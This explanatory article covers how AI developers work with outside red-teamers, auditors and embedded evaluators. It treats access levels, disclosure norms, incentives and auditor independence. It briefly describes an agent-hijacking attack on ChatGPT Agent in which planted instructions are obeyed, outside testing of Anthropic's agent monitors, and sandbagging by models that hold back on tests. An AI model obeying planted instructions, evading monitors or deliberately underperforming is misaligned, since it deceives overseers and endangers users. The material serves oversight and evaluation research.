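# Relations between AI developers' security teams and outside red-teamers and auditors

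## Who tests AI systems, and on what footing

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, employ staff to secure and test those models. Outside testers include specialist firms, nonprofit research groups, government institutes, academics and private individuals. Some work under contract with the developer, and a few now have desks in its offices. Others test the models through ordinary accounts. The developer controls most of what outside testers can see and often has a say in what they publish. The testers can embarrass the developer or accidentally reveal technical knowledge that its competitors want.

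The case for involving outsiders rests on the fact that developers know more about their systems than anyone else does. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone cannot close this gap, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and because the public has good reason to doubt a company's assessment of itself. They propose letting independent experts see the confidential material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic gives much the same reason for using outsiders in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that some of what it knows could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An evaluator here is any outside person or body that tests a model or a company's safety practices.

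### Inside the company

A developer's internal security team protects its systems, tests its models and receives reports of flaws. The team's security specialists tend to see every outsider with an account as another way for a thief to get in. The worry has some basis. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests models from several developers, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public-facing infrastructure. The key gave access only to publicly available models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

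Safety researchers, who study how models behave and what harm they could do, benefit more from working with outsiders. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its researchers retrained it for harmful uses to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. Outside assessors reviewed the method over several weeks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), their recommendations changed the final procedure, and the company gave reasons for those it rejected.

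Lawyers focus on what the company could lose if the tester talked. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, confidential information covers the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product and the terms of the contract itself. Communications staff care about when a finding appears and how it is worded, especially around a product launch, because developers summarize outside tests in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

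An outsider who deals with a single point of contact may not know which of these departments refused a request. Finding out is useful because different objections need different solutions. Working on a locked-down laptop at the company's premises, for example, may fully resolve a security objection without addressing a commercial one.

### Outside the company

A red-teamer attacks a system, with or without an invitation, to find its weaknesses before an enemy finds them or an accident exposes them. A contracted red-teamer works under an agreement with the developer. An auditor checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard and reports a judgement. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months with access to internal systems. OpenAI calls this person an "embedded assessor". An uninvited researcher tests the product as an ordinary user, without a contract.

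| | What they may see | Who pays | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted red-teamer | What the contract grants, sometimes an unreleased model or one with fewer safeguards | Usually the developer, in money or free use of its models; some testers decline | The developer, which reviews and approves the text |
| Auditor | Non-public records, systems and staff, in proportion to the scope of the audit | Usually the audited company | The auditor, who publishes a summary or a redacted version |
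| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems and documents, except what the company withholds | Varies; some take no fee from the developer | Usually the evaluator, after the company has made redactions |
| Uninvited researcher | The product, as any user sees it | The researcher, an employer or a grant | The researcher, at the risk of an account ban or a lawsuit |

Individual contracts depart from this pattern in both directions, and the auditor's position is still mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues describe most outside assessments today as relying on public information and publicly available products. When a developer does open its files, it does so under a one-off contract that the public rarely sees, and it keeps substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one way to limit financial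 dependence, in which the nonprofit takes no fee and OpenAI covers only the computing costs, equipment and workspace.

Uninvited researchers have the least access and can publish anything, while contracted red-teamers have more access but need permission to publish. The embedded evaluators of late 2026, however, mostly obtained both deeper access than contracted red-teamers and a firmer right to publish, which suggests that the terms depend on bargaining as much as on the sensitivity of the material.

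The same organisation can hold several of these positions at once. In March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Government bodies are harder to classify. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute are state bodies, but they test models under voluntary agreements with the developers, which do not give them the power to compel access.

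### Red teaming and auditing

A red-teamer tests whether anyone can break a system. One successful attack shows that someone can, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that no one can, since a more patient or better-informed attacker might still get through. An auditor has to reach a judgement either way. In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, outsiders get deep but secure access to confidential information. They use it to check rigorously what a developer claims about safety and security, and to judge whether its systems and practices meet the standards that apply. ("Frontier" models are those no more than about a year behind the most capable.) The auditor they describe examines the whole organisation, including how it guards its models, uses them internally and makes decisions about safety.

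They also propose four levels of assurance to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

Much useful outside work is neither an attack nor a full audit. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, separates assessments that examine how a developer ran its own tests, and whether its conclusions follow, from assessments that apply independent methods. The gpt-oss review was of the first kind. OpenAI chose this approach because the experiments needed equipment and expertise that few groups outside the large developers have. For GPT-5, outside groups ran their own tests, including a virology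 test from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI also distinguishes red teaming, which tests the safeguards, from what it calls expert probing, which measured what the model could do without them. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, specialists worked through biological scenarios they had devised, using a version that refuses no request, and scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

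An audit's findings depend on the standard it applies. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than others, and took this as evidence of discrimination. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group. Both sides could cite the same data, but they used different definitions of fairness, and further access would not have settled which definition was right.

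There may be no agreed definition to use for the gravest AI risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks verifying and auditing are valuable roles for outsiders to aim at, but worries that people are promoting these roles before the science can support them. Companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors start with existing standards, namely the company's own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The two positions are partly compatible. An auditor can already establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised to run, but an audit cannot settle whether those tests show that the model is safe, which is a research question.

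METR's early history shows how easily people mistake informal testing for an audit. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions of the model to a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and that team later became METR. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), and they never had the final version, which had improvements relevant to the abilities they were testing. OpenAI acknowledged both limits at the time. Some observers still came to think of METR as an auditor for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR replied that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had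 formally expected its results to inform the decision to release. METR worried that the public would wrongly believe a watchdog was in place to raise the alarm.

### Black-box and white-box access

A tester with black-box access can only give the product inputs and see its outputs. White-box access covers the model's internals, chiefly its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the calculations they produce. Writers on auditing often include the training data and training process too. Vadlamani and colleagues assign white-box access to the company's own teams and black-box access to outside researchers and ordinary users. Trusted outside auditors typically get something in between, which they call grey-box access, such as documentation and evaluation procedures under controlled conditions. They add that nobody sees everything, since users and outside researchers encounter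 behaviour in daily life that controlled tests may never reveal.

Intermediate levels of access help testers interpret results. If a model does badly on a test of hacking skill, it may lack the skill, its safeguards may have made it refuse, or it may have recognised the test and held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. These can look alike from outside. OpenAI has given some testers versions with fewer safeguards, which helps them distinguish refusal from inability. It has given others the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer, because sandbagging may be visible only there.

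Access to a model, however deep, does not include access to the company around it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, its non-public evidence consisted of internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An outsider could have learned little of this information from a full copy of the weights.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities and coordinated disclosure

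A flaw is any behaviour or weakness of an AI system that can cause harm. A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the system's protections should prevent, such as take over a machine. A chatbot that gives false medical information has a flaw even if no attacker is involved.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack that combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with a weakness peculiar to AI. CAISI's testers found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. At first they thought these were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads and the agent obeys them. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker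 control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. Engineers can usually fix a software vulnerability by changing the code, but they can't fix a model's readiness to follow planted instructions by changing a single line, because it comes from the model's training.

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it to the developer first and publishes only after it is repaired or an agreed period has passed. Software security adopted this practice after years of bad experience. In the early 1990s, a researcher who found a flaw typically told the vendor or the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house at Carnegie Mellon University, and then waited. Many vendors did nothing because their customers could not see the problem. From 1993, frustrated researchers could also post to a mailing list called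 Bugtraq, and some published full details there, occasionally with working attack code, before the vendor knew of the flaw. This got flaws repaired, but attackers read the list too. Some vendors responded with legal threats or lawsuits. Hewlett-Packard threatened a group called SnoSoft under copyright law in 2002, and Cisco went to court in 2005 over a researcher's conference talk about its routers.

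The compromise that spread in these years depended on a deadline. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center announced that it would normally publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported, whether or not the vendor had a fix ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software, started in 2014 with a limit of 90 days. A deadline gives the vendor warning before publication but doesn't let it keep the flaw quiet indefinitely. In 2010 Microsoft adopted the term "coordinated disclosure" in place of "responsible disclosure", which many researchers had taken as a reproach.

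### Chronology

AI developers and their testers have had only a few years to work out arrangements of their own. The first tests, of GPT-4 and Claude, were informal, and the team that ran them took the name METR in December 2023. In 2024 researchers signed an open letter asking developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research. In October 2025 METR published its reviews of the gpt-oss experiments and of Anthropic's pilot risk report. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team had six members, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase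 of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

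## Why the two sides come into conflict

A developer may leave a report of a flaw unanswered for two months for different reasons. The engineers who would repair it may think the work would cost more than it is worth. The developer may feel free to wait because the person who reported the flaw has no way to put pressure on it. Or the message may have gone to staff who close abusive accounts rather than fix flaws. The outsider sees the same silence in every case, but the remedies differ. A repair budget would help with the cost, an outside body that can press the developer would help when the outsider can't, and a misdirected message may only need forwarding. Before proposing a remedy, it helps to find out what each person stands to lose, what either side could do without the other, and who in the company first dealt with the outsider.

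### What each side gains and fears

Security teams get little credit for preventing attacks but are quickly blamed for visible failures. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, observed in introducing a survey that companies do not always recognise or reward work on vulnerabilities, and that security teams are accountable for much work that other departments must do (SANS, 2020). It also thought that companies were commonly unable to fix well over half of their outstanding vulnerabilities with their existing budgets. An outsider who reports another flaw adds to a list the team cannot finish and gives managers another reason to criticise the team. Security teams at AI companies may depend on others even more, because changing a model's behaviour often means asking researchers to train it further.

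Companies may also see little reward in being safer than their competitors. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. An engineer at an online retailer told them that regulators were unlikely to single out her company for violations that were common across the industry, so it aimed to be "the second least" compliant. She thought being the safest would make the product worse for customers. Her view may not represent the industry, but it explains why an accurate report can be unwelcome when it identifies a harm that regulators have not asked about, because the report burdens the company without a matching benefit.

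Outsiders have the opposite incentives. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that organisers offered participants incentives ranging from fixed payment and prize money to an appeal to contribute to AI safety. Academics and independent researchers also build their reputations on what they publish, and a dramatic failure attracts more readers than a careful report that the safeguards held.

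Developers have some reason to fear exaggerated findings. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or use collections of prompts designed to make language models misbehave. One of them warned that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, "aren't always as harmful as they seem". A model may answer a forbidden question with instructions that are wrong or made up, and practitioners found it hard to decide whether that counts as a success. Many relied on other AI models to grade the answers, and one participant found that these graders could score the same prompt differently each time. A researcher and a developer's staff can therefore honestly disagree about whether a published success rate is inflated.

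Developers also worry about leaked secrets and about criminals who claim to be doing research. Someone testing whether a model will help build a weapon may type the same request as someone who wants the weapon. The developer can see the request and the account but not the intention. If it accepted everyone's claim to be a researcher, criminals could make the same claim to get around its rules.

Contracted red-teamers worry mostly that the developer will suppress their results, while uninvited researchers worry mostly that it will close their accounts or sue them. Either side can have good reason to be cautious even if most people on the other side behave well, because a single leak or lawsuit can outweigh the benefits of many successful tests.

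### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how these incentives can lead a developer to threaten a researcher and leave the flaw in place. Repairing the flaw costs the developer 100. If someone publishes the flaw before it is repaired, the developer loses 500 in emergency work, lost customers and bad press. If the probability of publication is *p*, ignoring the flaw has an expected cost of 500 × *p*, so repair is cheaper when *p* is greater than 1 in 5.

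| Situation | Chance of publication | Expected cost of ignoring the flaw | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher may publish | 30% | 150 | Repair, for 100 |
| A legal threat frightens the researcher | 10% | 50 | Ignore |
| The threat itself becomes news | 40% | 200 | Repair, for 100 |
| The researcher has set a firm deadline | 90% | 450 | Repair, for 100 |

At a 30% likelihood, the expected cost of doing nothing is 150, so the developer pays 100 to repair the flaw. A legal threat that cuts the likelihood to 10% lowers that expected cost to 50, so the developer saves 50 by leaving the flaw alone. The threat is worth making if lawyers' fees and ill will cost the developer less than 50, but the flaw remains open to any attacker who finds it. A firm deadline has the opposite effect, which helps explain why software security came to rely on deadlines.

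Before starting, the researcher makes a separate calculation, whose units need not match the developer's because each side compares only its own gains and losses. Suppose testing is worth 1,500 to the researcher in fees, prizes or reputation, but carries a 5% chance of a dispute that would mean a loss of 40,000. The expected loss is 2,000, so the researcher expects to end up 500 worse off and does not test. Testing breaks even when the chance of a dispute is 3.75%. If a credible promise from the developer reduced that chance to 2%, the expected loss would fall to 800 and the researcher could expect to gain 700 by testing.

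These two decisions reinforce each other. When researchers stop testing, publication becomes even less likely, and the developer has even less reason to fix the flaws it already knows about. Threats deter criminals much less, because criminals don't intend to identify themselves. A developer that relies on threats may therefore mostly deter the people who would have told it about its flaws.

The model includes harm to users only when it leads to lost business, a fine or a lawsuit for the developer. It covers a single encounter, but if a company treats one researcher badly, others may stop reporting to it. It also assumes that the researcher cares only about averages, but a student who would be ruined by a loss of 40,000 may refuse to test even at a 2% risk.

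It also assumes that every report is correct. Suppose only one report in ten describes a real flaw and checking each one costs 15. The developer then spends 150 to find the real flaw and 100 to repair it, so reading reports is worth the expense only if the chance of publication is above 50%. In this way, careless outsiders can make a company less responsive to careful ones, even when everyone in the company acts in good faith.

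The assumption that a repair fully removes the flaw fits ordinary software better than AI. Further training may protect a model against one attack but not against a reworded version of it. Spending the 100 then reduces the risk without removing it, and the researcher can still show a failure afterwards. The calculation also assumes that the company acts as one person. The engineers may have to fit the repair into their own schedule while the communications staff deal with the bad press, and neither department weighs one against the other.

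Comparing each side's estimate of the damage publication would do can help identify the cause of a dispute. If the developer expects little damage and the researcher expects a lot, they disagree about the severity of the flaw, and further evidence may settle the disagreement. If they agree on the damage and the developer still won't act, the likely obstacles are the cost of the repair and the question of who bears it.

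### Bargaining power

The developer owns the model and decides who may use it, for how long and on what terms. It knows what earlier tests found and often pays for the new one. Most outside testing is voluntary, so if talks fail, the developer can usually approach another evaluator or release the model anyway, while the first evaluator loses the access its work depends on.

Academic researchers who work through ordinary accounts have especially little bargaining power, and they make up most of the sample in an interview study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues. The team searched Hugging Face and Papers with Code, two websites where researchers share datasets and code, for people with experience of red-teaming datasets. They invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads and citations, and 22 accepted. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students.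 Three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. The interviews covered how participants chose which harms to look for, built their datasets and judged the models' answers.

Twenty of the 22 participants treated red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts for the ones that work. Nineteen tested single questions and answers, although a model that refuses a blunt request may comply over a longer conversation. None had worked on red teaming with specialists from outside computer science, and participants rarely considered which groups an answer might hurt.

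One participant, a PhD student in the United States, said that OpenAI had flagged the lab for violating its usage terms and banned it from the company's API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model. According to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, this happened because the lab's study necessarily involved producing and evaluating harmful content. Researchers often use APIs to grade results as well as to obtain them, so losing access can stop a study halfway. This is one person's account, from a study about datasets that was not designed to count bans, so it cannot show how often developers do this. It does show that a developer can end an outsider's project through routine enforcement, without disputing the findings.

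Alvarado Garcia and colleagues see the ban as part of a wider imbalance. Companies have the training data, the computing power and the models themselves, while academics depend on interfaces and rarely see a model's internals. They argue that this explains why red teaming focuses so narrowly on technical exploits. The ban is good evidence that academics depend on companies, but the claim about exploits needs more support. Their own interviews suggest instead that computer scientists chose the technical problems their training had prepared them for.

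Control over a test's written instructions is a less visible form of power. Feffer and colleagues tested its effect by simulation. They took the instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them to name different harms in more or less detail, and gave the resulting 45 versions to the same AI attacker. Across 22,500 attacks on five openly available models, instructions that named the harm very broadly or very precisely produced more successes than those in between. Instructions with examples were also associated with more successes, and instructions that explicitly defined the harm with fewer. Human testers may respond differently, but the results support Feffer and colleagues' view that the choice of instructions limits which harms an exercise can find. A developer that writes the instructions influences the result even if it has nothing to hide, and a reader who doesn't know the instructions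 cannot interpret that result.

Outsiders also have some power, since they can publish, warn a regulator or decline to take part. A well-known evaluator can also refuse to let a developer use its name, which matters if the developer wants the public to believe its safety claims. A favourable review does little to persuade the public if everyone knows the reviewer could not have published an unfavourable one. This may partly explain why the embedded evaluators of late 2026 obtained firmer publication rights than most contracted red-teamers have.

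An evaluator's influence over the developer also changes during a project. An evaluator with a good reputation has the most influence before it signs, while the developer still wants its participation. Once work begins, it depends on the developer for accounts, documents and answers. It regains some influence when it finds something serious, but a finding that arrives after the product launch can't affect the decision to release. When an evaluator complains that a developer has stopped cooperating, it helps to check what the developer still needed from the evaluator at that point.

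### How labels decide who handles the outsider

A company has to classify an outsider before it can respond. The classification determines which department gets involved and which rules apply, often before anyone has examined the finding.

OpenAI has responded differently to two groups of testers that deliberately got its systems to do what they should not. It publicly described CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent as an example of working together, but it banned the lab in the interview study after the lab made an OpenAI system produce harmful content. CAISI's attack was part of a joint test under an agreement with OpenAI, which knew who the testers were, whereas the lab's test breached the usage terms.

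Software companies went through a similar change of view. When Hewlett-Packard threatened the SnoSoft group in 2002, it put lawyers in charge of an engineering problem. In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, an interview on the security news site Threatpost, a specialist recalls that bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) were controversial 15 years earlier. A company with a bounty programme has already accepted that a stranger reporting a flaw may be trying to help, and it has staff ready to read the report.

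Testers often see themselves as helpers even when their methods look hostile. A red-teamer at a technology company told Ren and colleagues that he was there to test the system's defences and its users' reactions, and had no interest in stealing information. Interviewees from firms that sell red teaming put more emphasis on imitating malicious hackers when describing their job. A department that deals with real hackers will probably be unwelcoming to a tester who describes the work that way.

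Whether outside testing is oversight or a contracted service affects what happens after a serious finding, because the client of a service can narrow the work or stop it. An interviewee from an outside firm described a test of weather-prediction software in which the red team reached the underlying systems and paused sensors connected to the AI. The defenders could not fix the weakness. Leaders who had earlier liked some of the red team's output and considered using it for promotion were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. A contractor has little choice but to comply with such an order, whereas an auditor with a right to publish could report it as a finding.

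Contracts show whether a company regards outside testers as suppliers. OpenAI's contract makes the tester's own work confidential, which is normal for a supplier. Under such a clause, lawyers and communications staff handle questions about publication.

The easiest way to tell which label a company has applied is to look at the rule it cites. A reply that quotes the usage terms probably comes from the staff who police accounts, and one that quotes a confidentiality clause probably comes from the legal department. In either case, the outsider can ask the company to send the technical finding separately to someone who can assess it, because arguing about the flaw with someone who enforces the terms is unlikely to work.

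### Red teams and defenders under one employer

Companies had internal red teams long before they had AI models to test. In ordinary security work, a red team simulates attacks and a blue team defends against them. Because both teams work for the same company, their quarrels show how much conflict remains when neither side is likely to sue or go to the press.

Little research exists on the subject, and it mostly reflects the red-teamers' side. *A Case Study of Software Security Red Teams at Microsoft* (Smith, Theisen and Barik, 2020) draws on interviews with 17 people across five of the company's red teams and concludes that the teams had a substantial effect on its security practices. *Understanding the Challenges in Red Team Exercises from Multiple Stakeholder Perspectives* (Taguchi, Matsumoto and colleagues) draws on interviews with red-teamers and the coordinators who oversee exercises.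 It reports gaps in motivation between the groups involved, as well as technical difficulties.

Practitioners' accounts suggest why red teams and defenders come into conflict. *Friction Between Red Teams and Incident Response*, a post on a practitioner's blog, points out that an exercise also assesses the people defending the system. It recommends announcing most exercises to the whole security team, keeping one or two a year secret, and following the secret ones with a full report on how the defenders performed. Without that report, the post argues, defenders see no purpose in the stress and lose respect for their managers. Black Hills Information Security's *Same Problem, Different Angles* says that red teams and blue teams (the defenders) have little contact in most organisations, partly by design.

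The usual proposal is to bring the two sides together. Dale (2019), in *Red, Blue and Purple Teams*, calls the adversarial relationship outdated and recommends a joint "purple team". Microsoft's *MORSE security team takes proactive approach to finding bugs* describes a group of more than 60 people that secures the Windows code and combines red, blue and green teams, with the green team responsible for repairs. LWN, a technology news site, reports that after a theft at the games company EA, the defenders worked out from their logs which interfaces the thief had attacked, then asked the red team to reproduce the attack as evidence. The collaboration led to an arrest. It helped that both teams were pursuing the same thief and that the red team was not being asked to judge the defenders' performance.

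The Chinese interviews are closer to the situation of AI developers and describe worse relations. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after the software was built, when a serious finding meant expensive rework and delay. On the fifth day of one test, a manager hinted that the red team should let the blue team win. One government project set six junior red-teamers against 17 senior engineers. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience in the work, and their accounts are weak evidence about the largest American developers. Still, the pressure the interviewees described came from late testing and unequal rank, which can occur in any company.

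Some lessons from internal red teams also apply to outsiders. Defenders who feel judged by a colleague's test will probably feel the same about a stranger's, and a finding just before launch will be unwelcome whoever makes it. A promise not to sue would not remove these causes of conflict. Other lessons apply poorly. A shared manager can order two internal teams to cooperate and can see both sides' evidence, but a developer and an independent evaluator have no such manager. Internal red-teamers also have no separate audience to satisfy, whereas an evaluator that keeps quiet to preserve good relations fails the public that relies on its report.

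The purple-team remedy needs particular care for the same reason. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for weaknesses that the training suggests, and become less creative. An evaluator embedded with the company's staff for months could develop the same habit while gaining much better information. One check is to ask someone who has had no contact with the developer to propose a few tests, and see whether the evaluator had thought of them.

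## Choosing and paying an outside evaluator

Before it signs a contract, while it still has influence over the developer, an evaluator needs to settle the terms that protect its independence: who selects it, who pays it, what other business it may do with the developer, and how long staff must wait before moving between the two organizations. The developer currently has the most say over all of these terms. In September 2026, executives of six American companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that no uniform set of rules governs such work and that evaluators have potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

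### How a finding can change without a lie

Letting a developer choose its own evaluator can distort what the public learns even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five competent evaluators would estimate the chance that an attacker could defeat a model's safeguards at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. A developer that knows their earlier work can hire the one most likely to estimate 10%. That evaluator reports what it believes and the developer publishes the report unchanged, but readers see an estimate that is half the average of the five. If the developer also drops evaluators after harsh reports, strict evaluators gradually lose work to lenient ones. An outside body could choose the evaluator instead, or draw lots among qualified ones, but it might pick one that lacks the right skills for the job.

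Payment affects the many small judgements that testing requires. An evaluator must decide whether an odd result deserves another week of work, and whether to write that a model "could" or "probably would" cause harm. If it hopes the client will hire it again, it has a reason to decide in the client's favour, and may do so without noticing. A flat fee paid in advance stops the developer from rewarding a particular finding, but the evaluator may still want the next contract. An evaluator funded by donors does not need that contract, but donors who give because they fear AI may lose interest if it keeps finding little risk.

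An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter more than the evaluation fee. A consulting firm that earns far more from selling a developer's products than from testing them has a lot to lose from a damaging report. Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

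Conflicts of interest can arise when staff move, or hope to move, between evaluators and developers. An evaluator's employee who wants a job at the developer may avoid offending future colleagues, and a former developer employee may have to evaluate a system they helped build. A cooling-off period, or compulsory wait between the two jobs, reduces both problems but doesn't address shares in the developer that a former employee still owns. A long wait also wastes knowledge, because knowledge about training AI models goes out of date quickly. Keeping former employees off projects that involve their own past work may achieve much of the benefit while wasting less knowledge.

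### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that such terms change what auditors report comes from audits of factory pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited three times a year to measure pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases. Each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly.

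The system's rules already required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (about $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The low price suggested that some auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported.

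The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 under new rules and left the other 240 in the existing system. Each plant under the new rules had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these rechecks would happen but not where. In the second year the fund tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

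Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants in the existing system and found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The results were especially bad for airborne particles, where auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit and the colleges found 59%. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings, which suggests that auditors were inventing figures that would look legal without attracting attention.

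The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the change. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings under the new rules fell in the suspicious band, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

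Pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations less than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is consistent with the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for plants far above the limit. The average depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the existing system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

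The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much each rule contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had an effect of their own, but they began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts work together. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses, the plant can shop for a lenient auditor. A plant can also pay its auditor on the side if nobody rechecks the readings.

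### From factories to AI models

The finding most likely to carry over is that the same firms reported differently under different terms. A developer therefore cannot answer doubts about an evaluator just by pointing to its good character. Rules also provide little reassurance if nobody checks the work, since Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could serve one client and threatened to decertify dishonest auditors.

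Rechecking results would be much harder for AI than for pollution. If two laboratories measure the same pollutant with the same equipment and get very different results, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Two honest evaluators may therefore disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, with no third measurement to settle the matter. A second evaluator could still rerun a sample of the tests on the same version of the model, or reread the transcripts to see whether it classifies them the same way. These checks would catch carelessness and some leniency, but not a poorly chosen test.

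A lottery requires a reasonable number of interchangeable candidates. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, but only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced AI models. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know the client is expensive. For AI, that might mean choosing one of three or four qualified evaluators at random for a two-year term.

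The fall in pollution depended on a regulator that could shut plants down. Most AI evaluation is voluntary, and the experiment does not show that more truthful reports would improve a developer's behavior if the only penalty were bad publicity. The gain in honesty may also be smaller in AI. Many Gujarat auditors appear to have made up numbers for a low fee, while AI evaluators are few, well known and closely watched by the public. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation is a stronger incentive in markets with few auditors, but add that recent American experience suggests it is not enough without a regulator.

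### Proposed standards of independence

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and staff to observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They ask for more independence at higher levels of assurance, of which they define four.

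| Level | Duration and rough cost | Independence of the auditor | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Accreditation, cooling-off periods, income from varied sources, disclosed terms | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the samples examined |
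| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors, with payment from a source other than the company | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Completely new methods of evasion |

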